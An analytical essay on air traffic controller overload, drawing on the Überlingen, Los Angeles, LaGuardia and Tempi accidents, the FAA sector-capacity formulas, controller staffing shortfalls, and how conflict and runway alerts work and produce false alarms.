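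Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and gives the two crews opposite instructions. Moments after the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, the system instructed them to climb and the freighter's crew to descend. The freighter's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller repeated his instruction and told the Tupolev's crew that the freighter was at their two o'clock, when it was at their ten o'clock.

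The controller then believed he had solved the problem and went back to the other workstation to answer the A320. That call overlapped with one from the freighter's crew reporting their own descent, and he did not hear them. A conflict alert sounded once in the control room 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody noticed it. Either the controller's instruction or the onboard system alone would have kept the aircraft apart.

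According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that controllers noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew descended against the onboard instruction. It also named systemic causes, including unclear and contradictory rules on the onboard system, a roster that left workstations unstaffed at night and a management that tolerated this. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU criticised Skyguide more widely than any other party, and that the company accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

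The BFU did not list workload as a cause. Its investigators thought that one controller could have handled three aircraft safely, even in fallback mode, and that a lone controller at night was ordinarily more at risk from having too little to do. But their analysis describes the controller's workload as rising "subtly and continuously" until he could no longer keep track of the upper airspace. These statements are compatible if the three aircraft were not the main source of the load. The telephone, the second screen and the walking back and forth took up the time he needed to scan the first screen.

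No single addition to his workload was alarming enough to make the controller ask for help, which would have meant telephoning the lounge and interrupting his colleague's rest. Skyguide's daytime rules for working alone required a supervisor to keep checking the controller's load, but at night he was his own supervisor. Two other people in the room, a system manager and a technical expert, could have helped him with the equipment. Nobody had told him why they were there, and he thought the expert was another technician.

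### Los Angeles and Boston: a forgotten clearance

At Los Angeles on 1 February 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed on top of a small SkyWest airliner waiting on the runway, and 35 people died. The local controller had told the SkyWest crew to wait there for take-off. She then tried four times to reach a Wings West airplane whose crew had left her frequency by mistake. After that crew answered, she cleared the 737 to land on the same runway, and it hit the SkyWest airplane 68 seconds later.

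The controller had a chance during those 68 seconds to notice that the SkyWest airplane was still on the runway. A second Wings West airplane, of the same type as the SkyWest one, called to say it was ready for take-off. A colleague had not yet given her the paper strip for that flight, and she mistook the caller for the SkyWest airplane. Its crew told her they were on a taxiway, so she concluded that the runway was clear.

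The airport's ground radar was out of service. Rooftop lights caused glare in the tower windows at the spot where the airplane was waiting, and the 737's crew could not pick it out among the runway lights. The controller had no further radio calls from the waiting airplane to remind her it was there, so she depended on her memory and the flight strips.

Traffic was not heavy at the time. The NTSB attributed the accident to tower procedures that gave the local controller too little backup, which led to her loss of situation awareness, and to the FAA's poor oversight of the tower's managers. It also found that a supervisor had noted weaknesses in her last performance review, including losing awareness and misidentifying aircraft, and that nobody had dealt with them. The controller's performance was therefore part of the explanation, but the tower also had no reliable way to catch the kinds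 of mistakes the supervisor had noted.

A similar lapse nearly caused a collision at Boston in June 2026. According to the NTSB's account, reported by Cooper (2026) in *Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm*, a false warning light slowed one airplane's take-off and the controller forgot which airplane he had cleared. The delay presumably kept the clearance open longer than he expected, giving him more time to forget it.

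### LaGuardia: two frequencies and a silent alarm

On the night of 22 March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York struck a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026) reports that 39 people were taken to hospital, six with serious injuries.

Two controllers were on duty, as scheduled for that shift. Two days after the accident, Michigan Public (2026) reported that the NTSB had conflicting information about which of them was working as ground controller. The preliminary report, published on 23 April, clarified their roles. According to AVweb's summary, *NTSB Prelim*, the ground controller was also in charge of the tower and was dealing with an airplane that had abandoned two take-offs and declared an emergency. Meanwhile, the local controller was transmitting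 on both the local and ground frequencies.

Seven emergency vehicles were on their way to that airplane and had to cross runway 4. The local controller cleared the jet to land at 11:35:07 p.m. At 11:37:04, with the jet about 130 feet above the ground, the same controller cleared the vehicles to cross. The controller told them to stop eight seconds later, and again eight seconds after that. The jet hit the leading truck about four seconds later.

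Press accounts differ on where the truck was when the controller first called. CBS News' *Firefighter in deadly LaGuardia Airport runway crash heard "stop" message* describes the vehicles as already crossing the runway. But *Runway warning lights were functioning before deadly LaGuardia Airport collision* (McMichael, Sweeney and colleagues, 2026) gives distances from the preliminary report that put the truck 100 feet short of the runway at the second call, so it must have been further away at the first.

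The controller therefore spotted the mistake within eight seconds, faster than any average detection time in Crutchfield's experiment with tower controllers. The correction failed because the people in the truck did not act on it in time. One of them told investigators that he heard "stop stop stop" but did not know who it was for. He understood only when the controller named his truck, and by then it was entering the runway.

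The airport's surface radar system, ASDE-X, is meant to warn controllers when an aircraft and a vehicle are at risk of colliding on a runway, but it gave no alert. None of the seven vehicles carried a transponder, a device that identifies a vehicle to the system, so ASDE-X could not reliably distinguish or track them. Red lights at the runway entrance were working and stayed on until about the time the truck reached the runway's edge. The preliminary report does not explain why the driver passed them.

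The NTSB has not assigned a cause to the LaGuardia runway collision. Wilder (2026), in *ASDE-X Failed To Alert in LaGuardia Runway Collision*, reported that the final report would take 12 to 24 months. "High tower workload" is AVweb's own phrase for the period. The preliminary facts show that one controller was covering two frequencies, but not whether this is why the controller cleared the truck to cross.

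### Tempi: a wrong route with little technical protection

On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Tempi, in northern Greece, and 57 people died. The stationmaster at Larissa, who was doing a signaller's work, had sent the passenger train north while the points were still set for the southbound track. He had also given the driver spoken authority to pass a signal at danger. The two trains ran towards each other on the same track for about 12 minutes. That stretch of line had no working remote-control and train-protection system, which could have revealed the error or stopped the trains.

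Greece's air and rail accident investigation authority, HARSIA, published its findings on the Tempi train crash in February 2025. It blamed the stationmaster's routing error, together with poor training, staff shortages and a run-down railway that lacked modern safety controls. The findings bear on workload mainly through the staff shortages, which can leave each person with too much work but don't show how busy the stationmaster was when he set the route. A poorly trained stationmaster could have made the same mistake on a quiet night. Tempi is therefore better evidence of what happens when no technical safeguard stops a person's error than of the effects of overload.

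### The cases compared

| | Controller's tasks | What went unnoticed | Technical aids | Official conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, 1976 | Upper sector, alone during a shift change | The Trident's true height | Radar showed the wrong height | First a controller; later also both crews |
| Los Angeles, 1991 | Runways, plus a lost radio contact and a missing strip | An airplane waiting on the runway | Ground radar out of service | Too little backup; poor FAA oversight |
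| Überlingen, 2002 | All sectors and an approach, at two workstations | Two aircraft converging at the same height | Visual alert and telephone lines off | Late detection; descent against the onboard system; staffing and unclear rules |
| Tempi, 2023 | Train routes and spoken authority | Points set for the wrong track | Little working protection | Routing error; training, staffing and missing safety controls |
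| LaGuardia, 2026 | Runways, on two frequencies | A jet about to land, for eight seconds | Surface radar gave no alert | None yet |

At Los Angeles and Überlingen, a count of aircraft would not have warned of the overload, because the controllers had taken on extra jobs that such a count leaves out. Some of those jobs arose because equipment that was supposed to help had failed. At Überlingen, the failed telephone took up the controller's time and kept a colleague in Karlsruhe, who had seen the conflict, from reaching him.

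In several of the cases, the person best placed to notice the error was busy elsewhere or out of the room. At Zagreb he was looking for his replacement, at Überlingen he was resting, and at LaGuardia the second controller was handling an emergency. Each arrangement required fewer staff in quiet periods, but left the controller without a colleague to catch errors if the workload rose.

Technical aids failed or fell short in all five cases, but this pattern is partly due to how the cases were selected. When a conflict alert works and the controller turns an aircraft away, there is no collision to investigate. These five cases therefore cannot show how often working aids help overloaded controllers prevent collisions.

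### What a list of failures leaves out

The same problem affects the link between overload and accidents. Zurich had left one controller in charge at night for years before the collision. Any estimate of the risk of this practice has to include the uneventful nights, although they do not prove that it was safe. Suppose that towers combine two positions on 80 percent of evenings, and that 8 of 10 serious errors happen on such evenings. Most errors would then involve combined positions, even though combining them had not raised the risk. Accident reports do not give the hours worked with and without combined positions, so they cannot show whether combining them raises the risk.

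The reports can establish how an accident happened. The Überlingen investigation, for example, shows step by step how a telephone fault led a controller to look away from a radar screen. This is good evidence that this can happen and some evidence of what would have prevented it, but it gives little idea of how often the same thing happens without harm.

Investigators also have to choose among the many conditions that contribute to an accident. Chris Johnson, a computing professor at Glasgow, re-examined the German findings in his *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (2004). He built a more detailed timeline and selected root causes by asking whether the collision would have happened without each event. This test excludes irrelevant details but leaves many possible causes. The collision would probably not have happened if the second controller had stayed, if the visual alert had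 been on, if the A320 had been on time or if the Tupolev's crew had climbed. Choosing among these also requires judging which of them somebody could and should have changed.

The countries involved in the Überlingen case attached their own statements to the German report, each with a different emphasis. Bahrain, where the freighter's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on Skyguide's management. Russia argued that the freighter's crew could have avoided the collision because they could hear the controller talking to the Tupolev. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev had descended below the height the controller had assigned. All three points had some basis in fact, and each drew attention away from the country's own side.

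Hindsight distorts the judgment even of an investigator with no stake in the result. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of past events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. An investigator knows from the start which two aircraft will collide. The BFU writes that the conflict "should have become evident" to the controller with regular monitoring of the screen. That is true, but the controller had no way of knowing that this screen would matter more than the airplane calling him on the other frequency.

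Hindsight can easily bias a judgement that a controller was overloaded, or a witness's memory of how busy the room felt, but it does not alter a recorded time or a log of failed telephone calls. The case for overload at Überlingen rests largely on such records, which makes it stronger than the case at Tempi or, so far, at LaGuardia.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

In its Los Angeles report, the NTSB said that the tower's procedures led to the controller's loss of situation awareness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and one of the main critics of such language, objects that it gives the outcome a technical name and then treats the name as a cause. Saying that the controller lost awareness of the airplane on the runway restates that she did not know it was there, but does not explain why.

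In 1995, the psychologist John Flach described a circular argument in which investigators infer from a person's error that the person lost situation awareness, then use that loss to explain the error. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), arguing that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" relabel a phenomenon instead of breaking it down into parts that researchers can measure. Explanations that use these terms are hard to refute because almost any error fits them.

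Dekker added a moral objection in *The Danger of Losing Situation Awareness* (2015). He argued that an investigator who writes that a controller "lost awareness" treats the difference between what the controller knew and what the investigator learned afterwards as the controller's failing. The controller had some understanding of the traffic at every moment, and it seemed adequate at the time, so he or she could not have felt anything go missing. Dekker would have investigators reconstruct that understanding and ask why it made sense.

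Endsley answered her critics in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge that is separate from both decisions and performance. A person can understand a situation well and still choose badly, or understand it poorly and succeed by luck. Experimenters can measure that knowledge with SAGAT's simulation freezes before anything has gone wrong, which avoids the circularity Flach described. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had similarly argued in 2008 that situation awareness and workload are distinct, measurable concepts that help to predict performance and diagnose different problems.

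In Endsley's theory, awareness depends on attention, memory, experience, workload and display design, and the three levels help an investigator identify different remedies. At Überlingen the controller failed to look at a conflict on his screen, which is a Level 1 failure. An alert could have drawn his attention to it. The Zagreb controller did look, but his screen showed a false height, and an alert that used the same height would not necessarily have helped.

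This reply is convincing for experiments but less so for accidents. No one could pause the traffic at Los Angeles to ask the controller where the SkyWest airplane was, so investigators had to infer what she knew from what she did and what she remembered after the accident. Reasoning of this kind can become circular.

Investigators can avoid this circular reasoning by using evidence that does not depend on the outcome. At Los Angeles, the recorded exchange with the second Wings West airplane and the missing strip suggest what the controller believed and why. Once a report has set this out, "loss of situation awareness" is a convenient heading for the finding, but the explanation is complete without it. If a report has only the phrase, the investigators have not yet explained the error.

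## First view: limit what each controller has to handle

The most direct remedy for overload is to give each controller less to do. Controllers' unions and many NTSB recommendations start from this idea. A person can attend to only so much at once, and training raises that limit only slightly. Managers should therefore estimate in advance how much a controller can attend to and plan around that limit, as they would with a runway's capacity.

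Supporters can point out that overload is often predictable. Airlines file flight plans before departure, so managers can usually see a busy period coming in time to open another position or delay some flights. Spare capacity also protects against mistakes nobody foresaw. An alarm covers only the dangers its designers anticipated, while a controller with time to look around may catch a forgotten clearance, a misheard altitude or a truck on the runway.

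### Splitting and merging the work

When traffic is light, one en route controller may work two or more sectors as one, and the centre opens them separately as traffic builds. In *Airspace Capacity* (2025), questions and answers from a workshop of ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, Vern Payne described how the FAA does this. The controller working the combined sector briefs the colleague who is opening the new one, tells the aircraft there to change frequency and hands them over in the computer. Centres time the change using displays that forecast demand up to four hours ahead. Centres roster enough people to open every sector at a normal peak, plus a reserve for breaks and training.

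The controller who is already busy has to handle the briefing and the frequency changes, so a late split adds to that controller's workload before reducing it.

Towers merge jobs in much the same way. In *'Playing with fire'*, Skores and Muntean quote Harvey Scolnick, a controller for 42 years, who says every facility combines positions as traffic winds down, especially at night. One person may then handle ground control, local control and route clearances.

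### Holding traffic below a threshold

Once every sector is open, or nobody is left to open another, managers have to reduce the traffic. The FAA gives each sector a number of aircraft called the Monitor Alert Parameter, and a computer warns traffic managers when it forecasts more aircraft than that. The warning triggers a review, but the number is not a legal maximum. Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter* rules, traffic managers should look at least an hour ahead, and preferably one and a half to two and a half hours. They analyse the alert, tell the affected controllers' area what to expect and recommend a response, such as rerouting flights or holding them on the ground. They can lower the number during storms or equipment failures.

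From 1995 until late 2018, the FAA derived the number from the average time that aircraft spent in the sector:

*N* = *T* / 36

Here *T* is the average flight time in seconds. If aircraft take nine minutes (540 seconds) to cross a sector, the formula gives 540 / 36 = 15 aircraft. Handling 15 aircraft for 36 seconds each would occupy the controller for the full nine minutes, so the formula is a simple time-line analysis with the load set at 100 percent.

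Hof (2014) says in his training slides, *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity*, that human factors experts at the US Department of Transportation established 36 seconds as the average time a controller interacts with a flight. In Payne's account, observers sat behind controllers with stopwatches.

The table in the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) followed the formula up to a cap of 18:

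| Average flight time | Formula | FAA value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| 9 minutes | 15 | 15 |
| 12 minutes | 20 | 18 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 18 |

Facilities could adjust the value by up to three aircraft in either direction. Larger changes needed agreement from both the traffic managers and representatives of the controllers' area.

The result is the number of aircraft in the sector at one time, but it is easy to misread as the number that can pass through in a given period. In Hof's example, 20 flights pass through a sector in 15 minutes and spend six minutes each in it, and the formula gives 10. He calls this the capacity "for each 15 minute time period", which would mean that the 20 flights are twice what the sector can handle. But the sector holds only about eight aircraft at once (20 × 6 / 15). At the ICAO workshop, a participant asked whether multiplying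 the simple method's figure by four would give an hourly capacity, and Payne said yes. For a figure of 10, that gives 40 flights an hour, but a controller who can handle ten aircraft at once, for six minutes each, can handle 100 an hour.

The FAA no longer uses this formula. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), a notice to its facilities, explains that the old method ignored differences in complexity between sectors, missed changes over time and did not cover combined sectors. The FAA replaced it with a model of controller workload developed with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Payne says the model uses a year of traffic data and covers common combinations of sectors. He still recommends the simple method as a starting point for centres that have never analysed their capacity.

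The new model still leaves open how much spare time a controller should have. The FAA's workload threshold is 90 percent, while workshop participants mentioned 60 or 70 percent elsewhere. Payne attributes the difference to American computers, which handle more of the routine coordination and leave controllers more time to separate aircraft. That may justify a higher figure in normal operation. But if the computers fail, or technicians put them into a reduced mode for planned work, as they did on the night of the Überlingen collision, controllers have to do the routine work themselves when they have little time left for it.

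### Why the count misses complexity

Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2008), in *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, showed what the old formula left out. It covered the work that comes with each aircraft's entry and exit, such as handoffs, but not the work of keeping aircraft apart. Their model adds the two:

*G* = *b* + *tN*/*T* + 2*chvsN*²/*Q*

*G* is the share of the controllers' time taken up, and *b* is background work that does not depend on traffic. *N* is the number of aircraft, *T* their average crossing time and *Q* the sector's volume. Each crossing takes *t* seconds of work and each conflict takes *c*. The horizontal and vertical distances that define a conflict are *h* and *v*, and *s* is the average speed at which pairs of aircraft close on each other. The sector is full when *G* reaches 0.8.

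The important term is *N*². Doubling the traffic doubles the handoffs but quadruples the conflicts, because there are twice as many aircraft and each has twice as many others to run into. The conflict term also depends on the sector's size. With the values that Welch and colleagues found for level traffic (*t* = 25 seconds, *c* = 82 seconds, *h* = 7 nautical miles, *v* = 1,000 feet and *s* = 200 knots), 15 aircraft that take nine minutes to cross need 69 percent of the controllers' time for entries and exits, whatever the size of the sector. Conflicts add 24 percent in a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles but only 6 percent in one of 40,000. The small sector is over the limit even before counting background work, although the old formula gave both sectors the same threshold. Welch and colleagues warn that the old rule sometimes allowed dangerously dense traffic in small sectors, while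 its cap of 18 aircraft was too strict for many large ones.

Climbing and descending aircraft add to the difficulty because controllers can't be sure how fast they will change altitude. The model fitted real traffic best when *v* increased with the share of aircraft changing altitude, from 1,000 feet when all were level to about 2,700 feet when all were climbing or descending.

Welch and colleagues chose the work times by fitting the model to peak traffic in 425 sectors in the north-eastern United States. In the version with measured crossing times, 169 sectors peaked within two aircraft of the predicted limit and only four exceeded it by more than that. The rest peaked lower, perhaps because demand was low. This is a reasonable fit, but peak traffic shows what controllers have handled, not what they can handle safely. The best fit also allowed no time for repeated checks on each aircraft,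 though controllers certainly make them, so the 25 and 82 seconds probably include some of that work.

The French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio had already found in 1971 that the time controllers spend on each aircraft varies with traffic, but both formulas treat it as fixed. Sperandio studied approach controllers, who line up aircraft for landing. In light traffic they planned a direct route for each aircraft, taking account of its speed and performance. As traffic rose they considered fewer facts about each one, and in heavy traffic they turned to standard procedures that treated all aircraft much alike. Their workload rose less steeply than the traffic because they changed their method.

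The 36 seconds therefore partly reflected how busy the controllers were when the observers timed them. A controller with 18 aircraft in a nine-minute sector has 30 seconds for each and may well manage, so any one number is harder to defend as the capacity of a sector. Exceeding the number is still risky, since controllers may save those six seconds by dropping checks that matter only when something goes wrong.

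### Deciding when to split

En route controllers at least have traffic managers who look ahead for them. In the Washington tower, the split depended on the controller asking for it or the supervisor noticing the need.

A controller's request for help is a weak trigger. Judging one's own workload takes attention, and an overloaded controller has little to spare. Traffic also rises and falls by the minute, so the need can seem to pass, as it did for the Washington controller when one helicopter left. By the time the need is obvious, the controller may have no time to brief a colleague. Asking is also socially awkward, because somebody has to come back from a break and the controller may see asking as an admission of weakness.

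The NTSB (2026) therefore directed much of its advice at supervisors. In a letter to the FAA on 17 February, it asked for limits on how long they may work without relief, which each facility could adapt to its own staffing. It also asked for a risk assessment tool to help them make decisions such as whether to split positions. Homendy told Congress that the Washington supervisor had a list of factors to consider before combining positions, but no guidance on weighing the risks or reducing them.

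The NTSB did not specify what the tool should look like. At Washington, traffic grew from eight aircraft to twelve in under six minutes, so a supervisor filling in a form every hour would have missed the increase. But Homendy names three risks that a supervisor could have noted much earlier: darkness, steady helicopter traffic and arrivals coming in closer together than the tower had asked. A tool that added up these risks in advance could have favoured keeping the positions separate for the whole evening.

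The argument for time limits rests on the supervisor's long stretch without a break and on laboratory evidence that people detect complex conflicts more slowly after 90 minutes. But more frequent relief also means more handovers, when the incoming controller knows the traffic least. Historically, more American operational errors came early in a controller's session than late. That alone is weak evidence that the early minutes are riskier, because every session has a first ten minutes and fewer reach a second hour, but it is a reason to pair time limits with careful briefings. Congress also may not enact the limits. In comments on a House bill, the NTSB objected that the bill's provision would not carry out the recommendation, because supervisors do not belong to the bargaining unit whose breaks the FAA and the union have already agreed on.

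Other recommendations in the letter would reduce the traffic itself. The NTSB asked the FAA to cap airline operations at Washington per 30-minute period, so that airlines could not bunch their flights within an hour. It also asked the FAA to reassess the airport's arrival rate, make full use of a system that spaces arrivals by time, and have towers at busy airports check that the gaps between arrivals are large enough.

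LaGuardia has a fixed rule that applies whether or not anyone notices a problem. Reuters (2026) obtained the tower's 2023 procedures, which forbid merging all positions into one before midnight or 90 minutes after the start of the shift, whichever is later. The rule goes back to a 1997 collision between a private jet and a vehicle. Reuters says the tower may have broken it on the night of the fire truck collision, which happened at about 11:37 p.m. But a second controller nominally had the ground position, so it is not clear that anyone had formally combined the positions.

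The rule is based on the assumption that traffic will have fallen by midnight. Bad weather had delayed many flights that evening, and 70 took off or landed between 10 p.m. and 11:37 p.m., compared with an average of 53. Former NTSB managing director Peter Goelz told Skores and Muntean that "you have to staff for the ultimate bad evening". Scolnick did not think the arrangement was a poor decision and called the collision a freak accident. A rule about positions would have been hard to follow anyway with two people in the tower and one of them occupied.

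### How many controllers there are

Splitting positions requires more controllers, and the United States is short of them. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 controllers. In April 2026, about 11,000 certified controllers were working and another 4,000 people were in training, including 1,000 certified controllers learning a new facility. *FAA Breaks ATC Hiring Record, But More Work Remains* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA hired a record 2,235 trainees in fiscal year 2026 but was still about 1,500 certified controllers short in August.

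The shortfall would be about 3,600 against the previous year's target, which AIN (2026), an aviation news service, gives as 14,633. The FAA has since lowered the target, and with it the calculated shortfall, mostly by assuming that each controller is available for more of the year. It multiplies the staff it needs on duty by a factor that allows for leave, training and other absences, and it cut this factor from 2.14 to 1.87. At the old factor, the new target would be about 14,400.

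The FAA based the change on a review that Congress had requested from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The review, *Actions from Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages* (2025), attributes the shortage to past limits on hiring and to controllers working in the wrong places, with inefficient schedules perhaps making it worse. According to FLYING Magazine, the review found that from 2010 the FAA had hired only two-thirds of the controllers its own models showed it needed. AeroSafety World's *Short-Handed* reports that a third of facilities were at least 10 percent below their staffing needs in fiscal year 2024.

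The controllers' union rejects the review. NATCA (2025) called the review's staffing model the root cause of the crisis and put the shortage at about 3,800. FLYING Magazine reports that the union had no part in drawing up the 2026 plan. Both numbers come from interested parties, since a union has reason to want a high target and an employer a low one. Even by the lower number, about one in eight certified posts is unfilled.

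Overtime has covered part of the gap. Shepardson reported for Reuters that controllers averaged 167 hours of overtime in 2024, 126 more than in 2013. The FAA says that recent levels far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime and lead to fatigue. It would rather improve scheduling so that controllers spend more of each shift working traffic. They averaged 4.7 hours of an eight-hour shift in 2008 and 4.0 hours in 2025, and the FAA wants to raise this above five. It calculates that five hours would be enough to meet its target with the present workforce.

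More time on position partly conflicts with the case for limiting load. It would let a tower keep more positions open with the same staff, which reduces the traffic per controller. But each controller would also spend longer handling traffic, and the schedule would have less slack. Some of that slack is waste, and some is the reserve a supervisor uses when traffic rises without warning. AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase* (2026) describes an agreement between the FAA and the union that may help to distinguish the waste from the reserve. Local managers and union representatives are to base schedules on expected traffic, and transfers will favour the facilities with the worst shortages.

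More staff do not help if nobody divides the work. In September 2025, the Washington tower had 26 certified controllers against a target of 30. On the night of the collision eight months earlier, enough controllers were in the building to open the second position. AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2011) reports that the NTSB cited several accidents and incidents in which a supervisor was also controlling traffic, often with enough qualified people on duty to separate the two jobs. In one case, the NTSB found that a single controller was working the local and ground positions while in charge of the tower.

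Supporters of limits can reply that shortage and habit are connected. Controllers told Reuters that short staffing leads to combined roles more often, and a crew that combines positions whenever it is short may keep doing so when it has enough people. Hiring alone would take years to change that habit. The NTSB wants towers to log each time they combine another position with local control, and why, which would at least make supervisors think of a reason.

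### Does splitting reduce the work?

Some controllers prefer combined positions because they then have nobody to coordinate with. The sector formulas suggest that they are right in some cases, such as when a sector would be split across the direction of flight. If a centre cuts a nine-minute sector in half this way, each half takes four and a half minutes to cross, and the old formula allows each controller 7.5 aircraft. Together they may handle 15, the same number as one controller before the split. The second controller adds no capacity because every aircraft now needs two entries and two exits.

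The model of Welch and colleagues gives a less pessimistic result. After a split, each controller still has as many entries and exits as the original one, but only half as many conflicts, since half the aircraft are in half the space. A split by altitude can also divide much of the entry and exit work, because aircraft that stay high throughout need only the upper controller. One controller at the ICAO workshop described a split at 29,000 feet in her centre. Most aircraft above that height were flying straight through, and the controllers below no longer had to break off to answer them. Payne added that American computers handle most of the coordination when an aircraft climbs from one sector into the next.

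Splitting a tower is harder, because the positions share the same airspace. Just before the Potomac collision, the seven airplanes and five helicopters made 66 possible pairs, and 35 of those paired an airplane with a helicopter. Separate airplane and helicopter controllers would have shared responsibility for more than half the possible conflicts, including the one that happened. That is a real drawback, but the helicopter controller would have had only five aircraft to watch.

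### Errors in light traffic

Most recorded errors have occurred in light or moderate traffic, but controllers also spend most of their time in it. Suppose a sector has 90 hours of light traffic with six errors and 10 hours of heavy traffic with two. Three-quarters of the errors occur in light traffic, but the hourly error rate is three times as high in heavy traffic.

Even a higher hourly error rate in heavy traffic would not show that load itself makes controllers less safe, because heavy traffic also means more flights. If errors and aircraft both triple in the busy hours, the risk to each flight stays the same. Errors would have to rise faster than traffic to show an effect of load, and they might do so even if controllers performed equally well, because the number of conflicts grows with the square of the traffic. A fair test would compare errors with the number of conflicts that controllers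 had to resolve.

The old counts of operational errors do not allow such a test, but facilities already collect some of the data it needs. The FAA requires them to log the time, staffing and any combined sectors for each of the most serious sector alerts, and to keep the log for 45 days. They also summarize sector activity for each of these alerts. Researchers could estimate the risk at different loads by matching these records with reported losses of separation and comparing them with ordinary hours. The NTSB's proposed tower log would serve a similar purpose for combined positions if it also recorded how long each combination lasted.

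Some errors in light traffic probably come from having too little to do, and an upper limit on workload won't prevent those. Merging quiet sectors gives the remaining controller more to do, so it may be useful at four in the morning even though it is dangerous on a busy evening. Managers then need a lower limit too, and they have even less evidence on where to set it than for the upper one.

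## Second view: give controllers automated warnings and AI advice

Limits on traffic help only if somebody sees the busy period coming. Nobody in the Washington tower did, and the supervisor was relying on much the same information as the controller. Supporters of automated aids want computers to monitor traffic, predict problems and suggest solutions, while the controller keeps the authority to decide.

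Supporters of this view argue that people and computers are good at different things. Twelve aircraft make 66 pairs, and a computer can check all 66 every few seconds, at any hour, whatever else is happening in the room. A controller can hear that a pilot sounds unsure, or find a way through when a storm closes a route. It seems sensible to let the computer do the checking and leave the judgement to the controller.

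Controllers have to read each warning and weigh each suggestion, which also takes attention. An aid relieves an overloaded controller only if, during the busiest minutes, it removes more work than it creates. A tool that saves an hour of work in the morning but adds ten seconds of checking to each decision at the evening peak could leave the controller worse off.

### How a conflict alert works

To generate a conflict alert, a tracking program first estimates each aircraft's position, speed and direction from successive radar returns. The aircraft's transponder supplies the altitude. The program then extends each pair of tracks in a straight line, often for up to about two minutes, and calculates how close the two aircraft will come. If the predicted horizontal and vertical distances both fall below set limits at the same moment, and still do after another radar update or two, the controller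 hears a tone or sees the two labels flash.

When the controller gets an alert depends on how far ahead the program is set to look. Flights A and B, the crossing pair, will both be at 27,000 feet in two minutes. With *m* minutes left, they are 1,500*m* feet apart vertically and 10.6*m* nautical miles apart horizontally, because A covers 7 miles a minute and B covers 8 at a right angle to it (√(7² + 8²) = 10.6). They will be within 1,000 feet vertically for the last 40 seconds before the crossing and within 5 miles horizontally for the last 28, so they lose separation 92 seconds from now. A program that looks two minutes ahead alerts the controller almost at once. A program that looks one minute ahead does so about half a minute later, with less than a minute and a half left before the crossing.

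If the controller has cleared A to climb only to 26,000 feet, safely below B, the radar track looks the same. The straight-line projection still takes A through B's altitude, so the alert sounds although nothing is wrong. Engineers can prevent this by ending the projection at the cleared altitude, if the controller has entered it in the computer. But if A's crew misheard "26" as "28", this version gives no alert until A climbs through 26,000 feet, 40 seconds before the crossing point. Some systems also read the altitude that the crew has set in the autopilot, which can reveal the mistake sooner.

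Near an airport, aircraft turn often and legally pass close to one another. Straight-line projections are less reliable there, and engineers have to set tighter limits to keep the number of alerts bearable. In the Potomac collision, the alert came only 26 seconds before impact.

Conflict alerts do not reduce a controller's work. They are a backup for conflicts the controller misses, so the controller still has to look for conflicts without relying on them, and also has to check every alert.

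### Alerts on the runway

Runway alerts work on similar principles, but the computer first has to establish what is on the airfield. Surface radar shows a moving object without identifying it, but a transponder sends a signal with a code that identifies the aircraft or vehicle. The signal reaches several receivers around the airfield at slightly different times. Radio waves travel about 1,000 feet in a millionth of a second, so the system can calculate the transponder's position from those differences. Many aircraft also broadcast their position, which they get from satellite navigation.

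The computer merges these reports into one track for each object and compares the tracks with rules for each runway. If an arriving jet is close to landing and another tracked object is on the runway or about to enter it, the controller hears an alert.

Both steps depend on reliable tracks. Rain and reflections from buildings can produce radar returns where there is no vehicle, so a system that alerted on every doubtful return would sound constantly in bad weather. A system that waits for a confident track can miss a vehicle that has no transponder, especially in a convoy whose radar returns blur together. The missing alert at LaGuardia fits this pattern. Putting transponders on vehicles is one of the few improvements that can catch more real dangers without adding false alerts.

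Even a perfect alert would have saved little time at LaGuardia. It could have cut some of the eight seconds the controller took to notice the mistake, but the controller would still have had to radio the warning. Red lights at the runway entrance warn the driver directly, without adding to the controller's work.

### Twenty false alerts for one real one

False alerts are hard to avoid because real conflicts are rare. Suppose a program examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft, one of which is in real danger. It detects 95 percent of real dangers (its sensitivity) and raises an alert for 2 percent of harmless pairs (its false alarm rate). On average it will produce 0.95 true alerts and 999 × 0.02 = 20 false ones. The chance that a given alert is true is:

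*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false alarm rate and *p* is the share of pairs in danger. The result is 4.5 percent, so a controller who hears the alert and assumes nothing is wrong will be right about 95 times in 100.

Engineers can make the program less ready to alert, but it will then miss more. These illustrative settings show the trade:

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | False alerts per 1,000 pairs | Share of alerts that are true |
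|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 20 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 | 15% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 1 | 44% |

In the last row nearly half the alerts are true, but the program misses one real danger in five.

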